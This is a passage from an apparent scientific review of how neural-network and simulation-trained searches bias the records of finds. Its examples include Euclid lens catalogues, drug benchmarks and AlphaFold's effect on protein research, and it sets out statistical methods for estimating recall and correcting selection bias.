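All three estimates are too low because the formula assumes that the two networks find lenses independently. In practice, both tend to find bright, complete arcs and miss faint fragments. Their finds therefore overlap more than they would if the networks were independent, which lowers the estimated total.

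The error can be large even when two networks don't influence each other. Suppose there are 600 lenses, and each network has a 90% chance of finding any of the 300 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 300 hard ones. Each network finds about 300 lenses, including 246 that both find. The formula gives a total of 366. Together the networks have found 354, so astronomers would conclude that only 12 were missing, when the true number is 246.

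More elaborate versions of the method use three or more lists to estimate how strongly the finds are related, but they still depend on assumptions about lenses missing from every list.

### Whether more networks and random checks remove the bias

The record used to measure Zoobot's sim-to-real gap came from a search that also relied on networks. Lines and colleagues acknowledge that most of its lenses were found because at least one of five networks scored them highly, and that the search probably missed lenses that are hard for such programs to recognise. They note, however, that the five networks were developed independently and that people also inspected randomly selected objects. The record therefore includes lenses that Zoobot missed.

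This is a good defence of their main result, since even on this record Zoobot's precision was only 24% when it had recovered half the known lenses. It is weaker support for the record being complete, because the networks trained on the same simulated lenses and may have missed the same kinds of real ones. People also inspected 40,000 random objects out of 1,086,554, but a lens that every network ranked low had less than a 4% chance of being included that way.

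A later search of the same data found some of the missing lenses. In *AgileLens*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with 27 real lenses instead of a large set of simulations. They trained a network, inspected its top selections, added the new lenses and the false alarms to the training data, and repeated the process. Experts then graded the final network's top 4,000 objects and classed 441 as definite or probable lenses, of which 130 were new.

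The main search had not listed 139 of the candidates, including nine that another team had found separately. It had excluded 52 before the networks ran, mostly because the galaxies were too faint, and had considered the other 87 without listing them. Most of those 87 were only probable lenses, so differences between graders may explain some of the omissions. Four were graded as definite. The original networks had ranked two of these too low for inspection, and volunteers had rejected the other two. Both the networks and the volunteers therefore missed lenses, but these results don't suggest that they missed many clear ones.

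The new lenses also show that an old record can understate a new model's precision. On the old record, 311 of AgileLens's top 4,000 objects were lenses, a precision of 8%. Counting the 130 new lenses raises the precision to 11%. Xu and colleagues report that the network's top 20,000 objects included 740 of 905 known lens images, a recall of 82%. But the 905 include images of the lenses the network had just discovered, which inflates the recall. Leaving out 130 images for those lenses lowers it to about 79%.

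AgileLens can also reinforce its own biases, because it is trained on the lenses it finds. The team noticed that it gave low scores to lenses that looked whiter than usual. They increased the weight of three unusual lenses by adding 67 altered copies of each to the training data. They had also tried adding 100 hand-drawn lenses to make the examples more varied.

The Euclid programme faces the same risk on a larger scale. Lenses from the first release trained the networks that searched the next one, and the lenses found there will train later networks. Lines and colleagues warn that the networks' preferences could grow stronger with each cycle. Human errors can also enter the cycle. If experts consistently overlook one type of lens, those lenses may enter the training data as non-lenses, and the networks will learn to reject them.

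To limit this, the Euclid teams keep simulated lenses in the training data and have volunteers inspect random objects. Holloway and colleagues report that the 50,000 random objects in the latest search included only one probable lens that the networks had ranked too low for inspection but volunteers scored highly. But the search covered 68 million objects, so that one could represent more than a thousand among them.

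Holloway and colleagues also show that measured recall can change a lot with the choice of record. They applied the same volunteer score thresholds to three sets of known lenses. The thresholds would have kept 64% of the lenses from the first release, 48% of those from an area that only experts had originally inspected, and 44% of those from the calibration field. The three sets may contain different shares of faint or ambiguous lenses, and none is complete, so none of these percentages is the volunteers' true recall.

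### Drug records shaped by earlier chemists

Unlike gravitational lenses, most drugs exist because a chemist decided to make them, so the methods of earlier chemists have shaped the record that scientists use to test new ones. Cleves and Jain (2008) studied this problem in *Effects of inductive bias on computational evaluations of ligand-based modeling*. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that a person or program uses to make predictions from data.

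Chemists often start from a known drug and change a few atoms, assuming that molecules with similar structures have similar effects. A computer program can apply the same assumption by comparing two-dimensional diagrams of which atoms are bonded to which. Other programs compare three-dimensional shapes, which can be alike even when the diagrams are not. Cleves and Jain analysed the similarities among known drugs and showed that past drug discovery was strongly biased towards two-dimensional similarity.

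This bias gives an advantage to programs that compare diagrams. In a common test, a program receives one drug and has to search a large set of molecules for other drugs that act on the same protein. If eight of the ten others are close variants of the first, a program that recognises only close variants can find those eight. A program that compares shapes may be better at finding an entirely new kind of drug, but the test contains few of those, and none that chemists never made.

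The score is still useful to a chemist who wants more variants of a known drug, but it is much less informative about a search for new chemistry. Cleves and Jain recommend accounting for the bias when preparing test data and interpreting results, and running simple comparison methods alongside the one being tested.

Machine-learning models can gain a similar advantage through benchmark leakage, when test cases match or nearly match training examples. Many models that predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein are trained on a database called PDBbind and tested on a benchmark called CASF. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) found many close matches between the two. After the team removed these from the training data, along with near-duplicates within it, leading models performed substantially worse. The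 team's own model still did well, so leakage does not account for all success on the benchmark.

Leakage and a biased record need different remedies. Removing close matches from the training data tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar cases, but the record still lacks the molecules that earlier chemists never made.

### From a biased record to conclusions about populations

Scientists also use records of finds to study whole populations, and a record can misrepresent the population even when the model's precision is perfect. In the example at the start of this section, every object that model A found was a real lens, but three-quarters of them were large, although only half of the population was.

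*Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) describes the 15,072 definite and probable lenses from Euclid's first major release. Most of the lens galaxies are massive and have largely stopped forming stars. Their typical stellar mass is about 250 billion times the Sun's mass. The typical Einstein radius is 0.85 arcseconds, about twice the average of 0.4 that theory predicts for all lenses.

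Part of this pattern is real, because massive galaxies bend light more strongly and are more likely to act as lenses. Part arises because Euclid can resolve rings only down to a radius of about 0.4 arcseconds. The networks and the people who checked their selections may have added to it. Holloway and colleagues inserted simulated lenses into the human inspection stages and found that people were also more likely to miss faint or small ones. Most lenses had to pass several stages, so these losses accumulated. The team has not yet published a selection function that includes the networks, so readers can't tell from the catalogue how much of the pattern the search itself produced.

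If astronomers know the selection function, they can correct for it. In the example, dividing the 300 large lenses by their 60% chance of selection gives 500, and dividing the 100 small ones by 20% also gives 500. But if the astronomers wrongly believed the search found 40% of small lenses, they would estimate only 250 existed. Xu and colleagues plan to measure their network's selection function with simulated lenses. Lines and colleagues point out that astronomers still have to check whether the results hold for real lenses. The sim-to-real gap can therefore affect the correction as well as the search.

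Herle and colleagues found that their networks' selection of lenses did not depend on how steeply a lens galaxy's mass density falls with distance from its centre. They conclude that measurements of this slope should be unaffected if the same is true of other networks. In their simulations, however, the slope was unrelated to the size of the lens. If heavier real galaxies tend to have steeper slopes, selecting too many large lenses would still shift the average slope.

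Measurements of the Hubble constant, the universe's expansion rate, are more exposed to this problem. The images of a lensed quasar change brightness at different times, and astronomers can calculate the constant from the delay if they know how mass is distributed in the lens galaxy. That distribution is hard to measure, so some have proposed estimating it from the much larger number of galaxies that lens other galaxies. This works only if the two groups of lens galaxies come from the same population.

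The networks trained by Herle and colleagues would select different galaxies for the two groups. In the quasar test, the median ratio of a lens galaxy's short axis to its long axis was 0.723 for all lenses and 0.670 for those that passed a 7σ cut-off. For the network trained on realistic galaxies, the median fell only to 0.713, even at 12σ. Combining the two samples without a correction could therefore introduce an error into the Hubble constant, and collecting more lenses with the same networks would not remove it.

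## Whether AI tools narrow what a whole field studies

A search that misses some kinds of lens or molecule does limited harm if other groups search differently, but many groups rank candidates with similar models trained on the same databases. If ten laboratories each test the 100 molecules that the same model ranks highest in one library, they test only 100 different molecules between them. They may test several hundred if their models make unrelated errors.

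Several large studies examine whether AI or shared data narrows research in this way. Nearly all cover AI or data in general, and none separates models trained on simulations from other models.

### A comparison of 41 million papers

The broadest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from the open database OpenAlex, published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of applying it.

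The team trained a language model to identify papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts. Its positive examples came from journals and conferences devoted to AI, and its negative examples were a random 1% of the other papers. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI. Their methods range from large language models to principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Measured against experts' labels for 1,320 papers, the model's F1 was 0.875. Because so few papers use AI, a false-positive rate of only 0.2% would account for about a quarter of the papers classified as using it. Such errors would probably make the AI and non-AI papers look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the difference the team found.

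A second language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates and place papers on similar topics close together. For each discipline, the team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random. They computed the average position c of each sample and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper p in it:

knowledge extent = max ‖p − c‖

They repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and smaller in all six disciplines. This extent is a distance, so the figure does not mean that AI papers cover 4.63% fewer topics, though the abstract describes the result as a shrinkage in the "collective volume of scientific topics". The distance also depends on the most unusual paper in each sample. Entropy, which reflects how evenly the papers are spread, was also lower for AI papers.

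Individual scientists seem to gain from AI. Those who used it published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations, and junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Hao and colleagues examined why AI use clusters in some topics. The amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal, while popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost nothing.

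These comparisons between two groups of papers can't show that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists on data-rich topics may have taken up AI because it suited work they were already doing. Papers that share a method may also have similar abstracts, whether or not that method is AI. Measuring the range of topics in papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, would be a useful check.

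Even if AI papers are narrower, science as a whole narrows only if those papers replace work on other topics. Comparing equal samples of 1,000 papers can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't account for how many papers each group produces. If scientists who use AI publish more, their work could span a wider range of topics in total even if each thousand papers spans a narrower one. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

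### How a fairly good option can stop a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate data can lead even rational searchers to favor the options it covers. The effect is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In one version of their model, five searchers face five projects. Each project is worth 15 with probability 20%, 6 with probability 10%, and otherwise nothing. Each searcher chooses a project in each of two rounds, and the values found in the first round become public before the second. Several searchers can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

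With no data, the projects look alike, so the searchers spread out and try all five. They have a 67% chance of finding at least one project worth 15, and each earns 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it in both rounds earns 12. Trying an unknown project first earns an average of 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total. Everyone therefore takes the known project, nobody finds a better one, and average earnings fall from 14.6 to 12. A searcher who explored would expect to earn 2.4 less in the first round, but would raise the expected second-round earnings of all five searchers, including their own, by 1.8 each, or 9 in total.

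In the two-region search, a wrong prediction kept the team away from the better region. Here the information is correct, but searchers stop exploring because most of the benefit of exploration goes to other people. The effect disappears if the known project is worthless or if top projects are very common, and it weakens when searchers have to compete for a project's value. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that follow-on projects in science receive about 79% as many citations as the first project, which suggests that this competition is often mild.

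In a test of the model, 180 participants, mostly students, searched for gems hidden in five mountains. Groups of five played 720 rounds in all. Revealing a medium-value gem at the start lowered the share of unknown mountains that a group explored by 38.6 percentage points. It also made finding the best gem 56% less likely and cut earnings by about 5%. Revealing a low-value gem had no significant effect. The model predicts that nobody explores after seeing a medium-value gem, but some participants did. When a gem paid only one player, revealing the medium-value gem made no significant difference.

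The team also looked for the effect in research on the genetic causes of disease. Diseases with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases with only weak candidates. The team found similar results when they used the overlap between human and mouse genes, which makes some genes cheaper to study, to separate the effect of early data from other differences between diseases. One weakness is that the score they used to define a breakthrough partly counts supporting publications, so it also reflects how much attention a gene received.

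A model's ranking could have an effect like that of the known project in the gem game if many groups can see the same promising but unexceptional candidates. But a ranking covers every candidate instead of revealing the value of one, and its scores can be wrong, so the effect may differ in size.

### Uneven coverage in materials databases

The data that models learn from were uneven long before AI. Chemists, for example, preferred a few popular amines. Trezza and Chiavazzo (2023), in *Classification-based detection and quantification of cross-domain data bias in materials discovery*, developed a way to measure this unevenness. One test case was SuperCon, a database of materials tested for superconductivity, the ability to carry current without resistance at low temperature.

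The SuperCon database has about 33,000 inorganic entries. Even the materials that failed to superconduct are a biased sample, because researchers mostly tested materials they expected to work. An earlier group tried to balance the data by adding about 300 non-superconductors, but people had picked those as likely superconductors too.

Trezza and Chiavazzo train a classifier to tell SuperCon materials from random materials in the Materials Project. If both databases covered the same chemistry equally, the classifier would do no better than chance. Higher accuracy means that SuperCon covers a smaller and more distinctive part of chemistry. An earlier proposal compared databases by the average atomic mass and electronegativity of their materials, but Trezza and Chiavazzo found that these two properties alone miss some of the bias.

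This measures the difference between two databases, and the Materials Project represents chemistry imperfectly. It lists ordered crystals, while many superconductors are disordered mixtures with fractional formulas. A classifier could therefore separate the two databases partly by how they record composition.

The classifier can also act as a filter, so that a model trained on SuperCon makes predictions only for materials that the classifier labels as similar to those in SuperCon. Trezza and Chiavazzo report that this removes unreliable predictions, both for superconductors and for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. But a group using the filter stays within the chemistry that earlier researchers chose, which can narrow its search.

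### More lenses in total, but in what proportions

The Euclid lens search is the closest of these cases to a simulation-trained search, because its networks learned partly from simulated lenses. It initially looks like strong evidence against narrowing. The first search found 497 good candidates in 63 square degrees, and the ECLIPSE catalogue of November 2026 contains 15,072 from about 1,900 square degrees.

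The number of lenses and the area searched both grew about thirtyfold, so the yield stayed at about eight lenses per square degree and the growth came from looking at more sky. Lines and colleagues report that the largest uniform catalogue from earlier images held about 3,000 candidates across 19,000 square degrees, roughly a fiftieth of Euclid's density. Much of the increase in density is due to Euclid's sharper images, but people could not have searched them unaided. The largest lens search by eye had covered about 100,000 objects, and Euclid's latest search covered 68 million.

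A tool can find more objects of every type and still narrow the mix that a field studies. Suppose a catalogue of 500 lenses includes 50 disc galaxies, and a later catalogue of 15,000 includes 600. An astronomer who studies disc galaxies now has twelve times as many, but their share has fallen from 10% to 4%. These numbers are invented, but all five Euclid networks do rank disc galaxies lower. Vincken and colleagues note that people inspect less than 0.1% of the objects each network ranks. They suggest choosing future candidates to cover a wider range of lens types as well as to maximise the total.

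### Whether AlphaFold drew research towards neglected proteins

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Google DeepMind released it in July 2021, and its public database now covers more than 200 million proteins. Researchers suddenly had predicted structures for proteins whose shapes nobody had measured, which makes it possible to compare research before and after the release.

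Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, tracked papers on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% of the proteins in their database already had a measured structure, so AlphaFold added little information about them. After AlphaFold's release, research on the other proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on those with measured structures, and by 35–40% in 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Papers about proteins without a previously measured structure were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that AlphaFold caused the shift.

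Before the shift, proteins with measured structures had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers on average as proteins without them, depending on how Hill and Stein counted. A 40% relative increase in papers on proteins without measured structures would still leave those with structures roughly 6 to 13 times as many. Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research, which they measured by published tests of whether molecules bind to a protein, but those data are noisy and leave out much of the work inside companies.

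*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examines which proteins researchers chose for structural experiments. The share of projects' structures that came from new protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend. The change appeared mainly among proteins for which AlphaFold gave confident predictions. In papers that use structural knowledge, attention to understudied human genes ended up 29% above its 2020 level.

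This is good evidence that the decline halted, but weaker evidence that AlphaFold halted it. The 4.4-point figure is based on the assumption that the old decline would have continued in a straight line, and laboratories were also returning to normal after the pandemic. The concentration among confident predictions is harder to explain by a change in the old trend or by the recovery from the pandemic.

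Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, and more unusual ones, but Hill and Stein saw almost no change in the total number of structures. Both results could hold if the most productive researchers adopted AlphaFold sooner, or if other researchers submitted fewer structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on earlier characteristics to reduce bias from earlier adoption by productive researchers, and they say they cannot rule out a streetlight effect.

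Sun and colleagues suggest why AlphaFold may differ from the general pattern that Hao and colleagues describe. They argue that researchers respond to how much a tool improves their perceived chance of success, which they express as a ratio:

gain = chance of success with the tool ÷ chance of success without it

If a tool raises the chance of success from 40% to 60% on familiar proteins and from 5% to 20% on unfamiliar ones, it multiplies the chances by 1.5 and 4 respectively. This makes unfamiliar proteins relatively more attractive to study, while a tool that helps mostly on familiar proteins has the opposite effect. Hill and Stein's example is molecular replacement, in which researchers work out a new structure from a similar known one. They found that AlphaFold's predictions can take the place of the known structure. Use of the method rose by 21 percentage points among proteins with no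 measured relative, and by much less among those with close ones.

A simulator can produce examples where measurements are scarce, so a model trained on them could also encourage work in neglected areas. But the ratio is based on perceived chances of success, so a simulator that wrongly rates an unfamiliar family of crystals as unstable would discourage work on those crystals.

### How to isolate simulation-trained models

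Hao and colleagues identify AI use from titles and abstracts, which often don't reveal whether a model's training data were simulated. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, and the gem game involved no model. Euclid's networks did learn from simulations, but there is no matching search by networks trained only on real lenses, so we can't compare the two to see what the simulations changed.

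To isolate the effect, researchers would have to record what each model was trained on, which candidates it could have chosen, and which ones people tested. They could then compare how widely groups with equal budgets spread their tests when they use a model trained on simulated data, real data, or both, or no model at all. They would need to report the number of tests in each region and each region's share of the total, since one can rise while the other falls. They could also measure whether groups that use the same simulator pick the same candidates more often than groups that use different ones.

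A before-and-after comparison like Hill and Stein's would be stronger evidence of cause, but it needs targets that the simulator cannot simulate. The Bern model, for example, simulates planets only around single stars. If astronomers began to rely on predictors trained on it, their observing time might shift from binary stars to single ones faster than before. The present list of 44 systems is too short to show such a shift, but the shift might be large enough to measure if a predictor ranked the thousands of systems expected from the PLATO telescope.

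## Ways to test and correct a search guided by a model

To learn what a model misses, scientists have to examine some of the candidates it rejected, or add artificial examples to the data and count how many the search finds. Both take time that could go to promising candidates. The Euclid teams have tried several of these methods on a large scale and published the counts, so most of the examples below come from their lens search.

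### Random control samples

Scientists can estimate a model's recall with a random control sample, which is a set of candidates chosen at random and examined in the same way as the model's choices. The estimate is the share of finds in this sample that the model would also have selected. Because the sample is chosen without using the model's scores, it can include kinds of object that the model always ranks low.

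When finds are rare, a random sample must be large to give a precise estimate of recall. At one lens per 2,200 objects, the 40,000 random images in the first Euclid search should have contained about 18 lenses. If the networks had ranked 12 of them highly, the estimated recall would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 87%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 340 lenses. People would have to inspect about 750,000 random images to find that many, more than two-thirds of the objects in that search.

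For the full release, the team drew 50,000 random objects. Experts had no time to inspect so many images, and a smaller sample would have contained too few lenses, so volunteers inspected them instead. Each image needed at least six votes, which meant at least 300,000 in all. Lines and colleagues report that the sample yielded five definite and 16 probable lenses.

Volunteers also miss lenses, and the team measured this separately. The volunteers had worked in two stages, first voting on whether an image showed a lens and then grading the promising ones. Experts examined about 1,000 random objects from the voting stage and about 2,000 from the grading stage, whatever the volunteers had thought of them. Holloway and colleagues used the three samples to estimate how many definite and probable lenses each stage lost:

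| Stage | Lenses it sent to the experts | Lenses it lost | 95% range for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 6,300 | 5,300 | 400 to 21,700 |
| Volunteers' votes | 1,600 | 7,100 | 3,900 to 11,700 |
| Volunteers' grades | 2,700 | 7,000 | 6,350 to 7,780 |

The estimate of how many lenses the networks missed is based on one probable lens, which volunteers found among 49,876 randomly chosen objects that the networks had rejected. At that rate, volunteers would find about 1,200 among all 60 million rejected objects. The volunteer stages kept only an estimated 24% of the lenses they judged, and dividing by 0.24 raises the estimate to about 5,000. The full calculation, which allows for chance in a count of one, gives 5,300. Dividing by 0.24 assumes that volunteers are as good at recognising the lenses that networks reject as the ones that networks accept. If the rejected lenses are harder for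 people too, the networks missed more lenses than estimated.

The loss of lenses at the grading stage is much better known, although the sample was far smaller. Experts checked 842 objects that the volunteers' grades had excluded and found 375 lenses. Because lenses are common among such objects, a few hundred checks are enough to estimate the loss.

By the central estimates, nearly three-quarters of the lost lenses dropped out after the networks had ranked them highly. The thresholds at the volunteer stages were strict because the experts could grade only 0.04% of the objects. Better networks alone would not have brought those lenses into the catalogue. However, the range of estimated losses for the networks is so wide that they may have lost more lenses than the two volunteer stages together.

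A random control sample can't reveal lenses that people fail to recognise. It also leaves out whatever the team removed before drawing the sample, in this case objects that were too faint, too compact or absent from the telescope's catalogue.

### Sampling with known probabilities

Scientists can learn more from the same number of inspections if they sample promising candidates more heavily than the rest. They then have to record each candidate's probability of being sampled.

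The Euclid team did this in its calibration field. For each of the five networks, volunteers saw all of the top 2,000 objects, half of those ranked from 2,000 to 6,000, and a quarter of those ranked from 6,000 to 14,000. They also saw about 30,000 objects drawn at random from all 1,384,127. (Vincken and colleagues put the end of the last band at 12,000, but only 14,000 fits the total of 6,000 objects per network that Holloway and colleagues report.)

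If π is the probability that a lens enters the sample, the total number of lenses can be estimated by adding up 1/π for every lens found:

estimated total = Σ 1/π

This method, inverse-probability weighting, gives the correct count on average. A lens enters the sum with probability π and then counts as 1/π, so its average contribution is exactly one.

A lens that all five networks ranked outside the top 14,000 could enter the sample only through the random draw. Its probability of inclusion, π, was 30,000 ÷ 1,384,127, or 2.17%, so it counts as about 46 lenses. A lens that one network ranked between 2,000 and 6,000 was left out only if two draws both missed it, so π is 1 − 0.5 × 0.978, or 51%, and it counts as 2.0 lenses. For a lens ranked between 6,000 and 14,000, π is 27%, and it counts as 3.8.

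The published counts allow a rough estimate for the 627 graded lenses:

| Best rank from any network | Lenses found | Weight of each | Estimated lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2,000 | 569 | 1 | 569 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 54 | 2.0 to 3.8 | 106 to 203 |
| Below 10,000 | 4 | 3.8 to 46 | 15 to 185 |
| Total | 627 | | 690 to 957 |

On these figures, the 627 lenses are 66% to 91% of those that people would have recognised by inspecting the whole field. The true share could be slightly higher than this range, because a lens that several networks placed in the partly sampled bands had more chances to be sampled and should get a smaller weight. The range is wide mostly because of the four lenses in the third row. The team knows the rank of each, so it could replace the range with a single figure.

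That figure would still be uncertain. Each lens that entered the sample only through the random draw adds 46 to the estimate, with a standard error of about 46. Even if the sample contained no such lens, the field could contain many, because a 2.17% sample has a 5% chance of missing all of 137 lenses.

Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a fixed number of checks among groups of candidates. If all checks cost the same, the total is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to:

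N × √(p × (1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p the share of finds in it. Applied to the losses in the full release, the rule assigns about 94% of the checks to the 60 million objects that the networks rejected, although fewer than one in 10,000 of them is a lens. The group is so large that even a tiny share of lenses has a big effect on the total.

The weights are only as accurate as the recorded probabilities. If an observer swaps a dull target for a more interesting one, the recorded probabilities for both are wrong. A group that had no chance of being inspected contributes nothing to the estimate, however many finds it contains.

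### Injecting artificial finds

Injection and recovery, the method astronomers used to check the data on L 98-59, can supply thousands of test cases where real finds are few. NASA's Kepler telescope looked for the slight dimming of a star when a planet crosses in front of it. The Kepler team added artificial dips to the recorded data, ran the usual software and counted how many of these dips the software recovered for each planet size and orbital period. To measure false alarms, the team also searched inverted or scrambled versions of the data, which should contain no planet signals.

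Gravitational-wave astronomers add simulated black hole mergers to their recordings in the same way, to calculate how far away they could have detected one. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO collaboration also tested the analysts' judgement, as well as the software, by secretly putting an artificial signal into the detectors themselves. The analysts found it and drafted a paper before they learned in March 2011 that the signal was not real.

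Such a test mainly takes computing time, plus inspection time if people are part of the search. Lines and colleagues found that brightness mattered most in whether simulated lenses passed the human stages of the Euclid search. When the arcs had a signal-to-noise ratio below about 10, usually fewer than 20% of the lenses passed all the stages, and a large ring did not make up for faint arcs.

The team did not test the networks on these simulated lenses. Networks trained on simulated lenses respond differently to them than to real ones, as the sim-to-real gap showed. An injection test with the training simulator would therefore give a recall close to 100% and reveal little about their recall on real lenses. The volunteers may have a weaker form of the same problem, because they practised on images that included simulated lenses.

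Injection can't reveal kinds of object that the simulator never produces. The simulated Euclid lenses poorly represent disc galaxies, mergers and groups of lens galaxies, and Lines and colleagues expect their results to overstate how well the search recovers such systems. In a planet search, injecting planets into a star's velocity data would show which planets the observations could detect, but not whether the random forest had chosen the right stars.

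Astronomers could reduce the dependence on one simulator by injecting objects from a different simulator than the training one, or by altering real finds, for example dimming the arcs of a known lens. They can also check whether a search recovers objects that other people found by other means. In the area of the full release, earlier work had found 549 lens candidates that a new inspection of the Euclid images classed as sure or possible lenses. The search had recovered 96% of the sure ones and 56% of the possible ones.

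This check needed little extra inspection, and it covered losses before the networks ran, which the random sample could not. Only eight of the 549 older lenses had dropped out by then, six of them because imaging artefacts had kept them out of the telescope's catalogue. But most of the older lenses came from ground-based images, which favour bright systems with large rings. Lines and colleagues therefore treat 96% as an upper limit for clear lenses, and estimate 81% from the random samples.

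### Correcting conclusions with a selection function

As in the earlier example of large and small lenses, astronomers can correct for a search that favors some sizes by dividing the number of lenses found at each size by the probability of selecting a lens of that size. The arithmetic is the same as in the calibration field, where the team set the probabilities itself. Here astronomers have to measure them, usually by injecting simulated lenses, so any error in the simulated lenses carries over into the corrected result.

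Legin, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Population-Level Inference of Strong Gravitational Lenses with Neural Network-Based Selection Correction*, trained a small neural network to estimate the selection probability, which is the chance that a search detects a lens with given physical properties. They first ran a lens-finding network on simulated lenses, then trained the small network on 10,000 lenses it had detected and 10,000 it had missed. Using the small network is much faster than simulating the whole search again for every theory that astronomers want to test.

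Their method fits a whole population at once instead of weighting each lens. Let λ stand for the average and spread of ring sizes in a proposed population, and θ for the properties of one lens. The share of that population that the search would detect is:

α(λ) = ∫ p_det(θ) × p(θ|λ) dθ

where p_det(θ) is the probability of detecting a lens with properties θ, and p(θ|λ) describes how common such lenses are in the proposed population. The method divides the likelihood of each detected lens by α(λ). Without this step, the fit would favour populations that look like the detected lenses, which are larger than average.

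Legin and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 detected lenses. To make the bias easy to see, they hid the arcs of every lens with a radius below 0.8 arcseconds, so the search could detect none of them. Without the correction, the estimate of the ring sizes was biased. Weighting individual lenses can't restore the missing group, because none of its members were detected. The population method instead accounts for them by assuming that ring sizes follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If small lenses were more common than that curve implies, the detected lenses wouldn't reveal it. All the images were simulated, so the test doesn't measure how well the correction works on real lenses.

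Astronomers can avoid much of this by studying only objects that the search seldom misses, such as bright lenses with large rings. *Mass-to-light ratio of elliptical galaxies* (2026) uses a "golden" sample of lenses from the first Euclid release to measure the masses of elliptical galaxies. It estimates that the sample is 64% complete but treats it as complete, assuming that the missing lenses are like the ones found. This assumption is safer for clear lenses than for the full catalogue, but the result could still be biased if the missing lenses differ, for example by having fainter arcs. The restriction also leaves small and faint lenses unstudied.

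### Comparing models trained on different simulators

A group with two simulators can train a model on data from each and compare the scores. If a candidate scores high with one model and low with the other, at least one simulator has probably caused its model to give a wrong score, and the candidate is worth a test or a more careful calculation.

The Euclid networks could draw on about 11,000 simulated lenses from one program and 5,000 from another. Mixing them gives a network more varied training data but hides any differences between the programs' simulations. Those differences are worth looking for because Lines and colleagues cite a study in which the same network performed very differently depending on the simulated data it had trained on.

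Comparing two simulators reveals fewer errors if they make the same mistakes. If each misjudges 10% of crystal families and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 90% of the families that the first simulator misjudges. If half of each simulator's errors instead come from a shared assumption, they will disagree on just under half of those families.

Shared errors are common in practice. Most crystal databases describe ordered structures at absolute zero, so they can all be wrong about a crystal that is disordered when chemists make it. Lines and colleagues cite a comparison of ten lens-finding methods, all of which did significantly better on simulated images than on real ones. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but disagreement is a useful warning, even though it doesn't show which model is wrong.

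A second docking program can easily score a million molecules, but a second planet-formation model takes years to develop and a lot of computing to run. An easier option is to rerun one simulator with a doubtful assumption changed. For the Earth-like planet predictor, Davoult and colleagues could train a second forest on systems whose planets interact for 100 million years instead of 20 million, and list the stars on which the two forests disagree. This comparison would test only that assumption, not the rest of the physics.

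### Setting an exploration budget

Researchers use a random control sample to measure how many finds a search misses, and exploration to change where the search goes next. The same tests can do both if researchers choose them at random within each group.

One way to choose the number of random tests in a neglected region is to start from the smallest share of finds that would matter. If a share p of the region's candidates are finds, n random tests all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of at least one find therefore requires about 3 ÷ p tests, which is 10 tests if 30% of candidates are finds and 150 if 2% are.

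A team also has to decide whether the information is worth its price. Suppose the favoured region yields a share a of finds, and the team expects a lower share b in the neglected one. Testing n candidates there costs about n × (a − b) finds. If there is a chance q that the neglected region really yields a higher share p, and R tests remain afterwards, then exploration pays when:

q × (p − a) × R > n × (a − b)

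In the two-region example, a is 15%, b is 5% and p is 30%. The team would lose about two finds by running 20 exploratory tests. If it has 500 tests left, switching would bring 75 more finds if the better outcome is true, or 7.5 on average if the team gives that outcome a 10% chance. Exploring is therefore worthwhile, even allowing for the chance that 20 tests fail to reveal the better region. With 50 tests left, the average gain is only 0.75 finds, so the team should keep testing in its current region.

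The calculation favours exploring early, while most of the budget remains, and exploring more in long programmes than in short ones. Other groups may also benefit from the results, as in the gem game, so a funder or an observatory has more reason to pay for exploration than a single team does.

The weak point is q, the chance that the model is badly wrong about the region, because nobody can calculate it from the model alone. Past failures in similar searches and disagreement between simulators are rough guides. A team that is very sure of its simulator will set q near zero and never explore, so reserving a fixed minimum share of the tests for exploration, such as 5%, is a useful safeguard.

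Some groups explore by testing candidates that the model is unsure about. Xu and colleagues plan to use this form of active learning in later versions of AgileLens. It usually improves a model faster than random testing does, but it misses objects that the model confidently and wrongly rejects. The search also has to test a few randomly chosen candidates to catch those.

### Tests with predictions fixed in advance

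The methods so far estimate what a search misses. Researchers can also run a prospective test to see whether the model's predictions are correct. They publish the list of targets, the model's scores and the definition of a find before anyone has seen the results, then report every outcome, including failures and targets they could not observe properly. The CACHE challenges for drug candidates follow this pattern.

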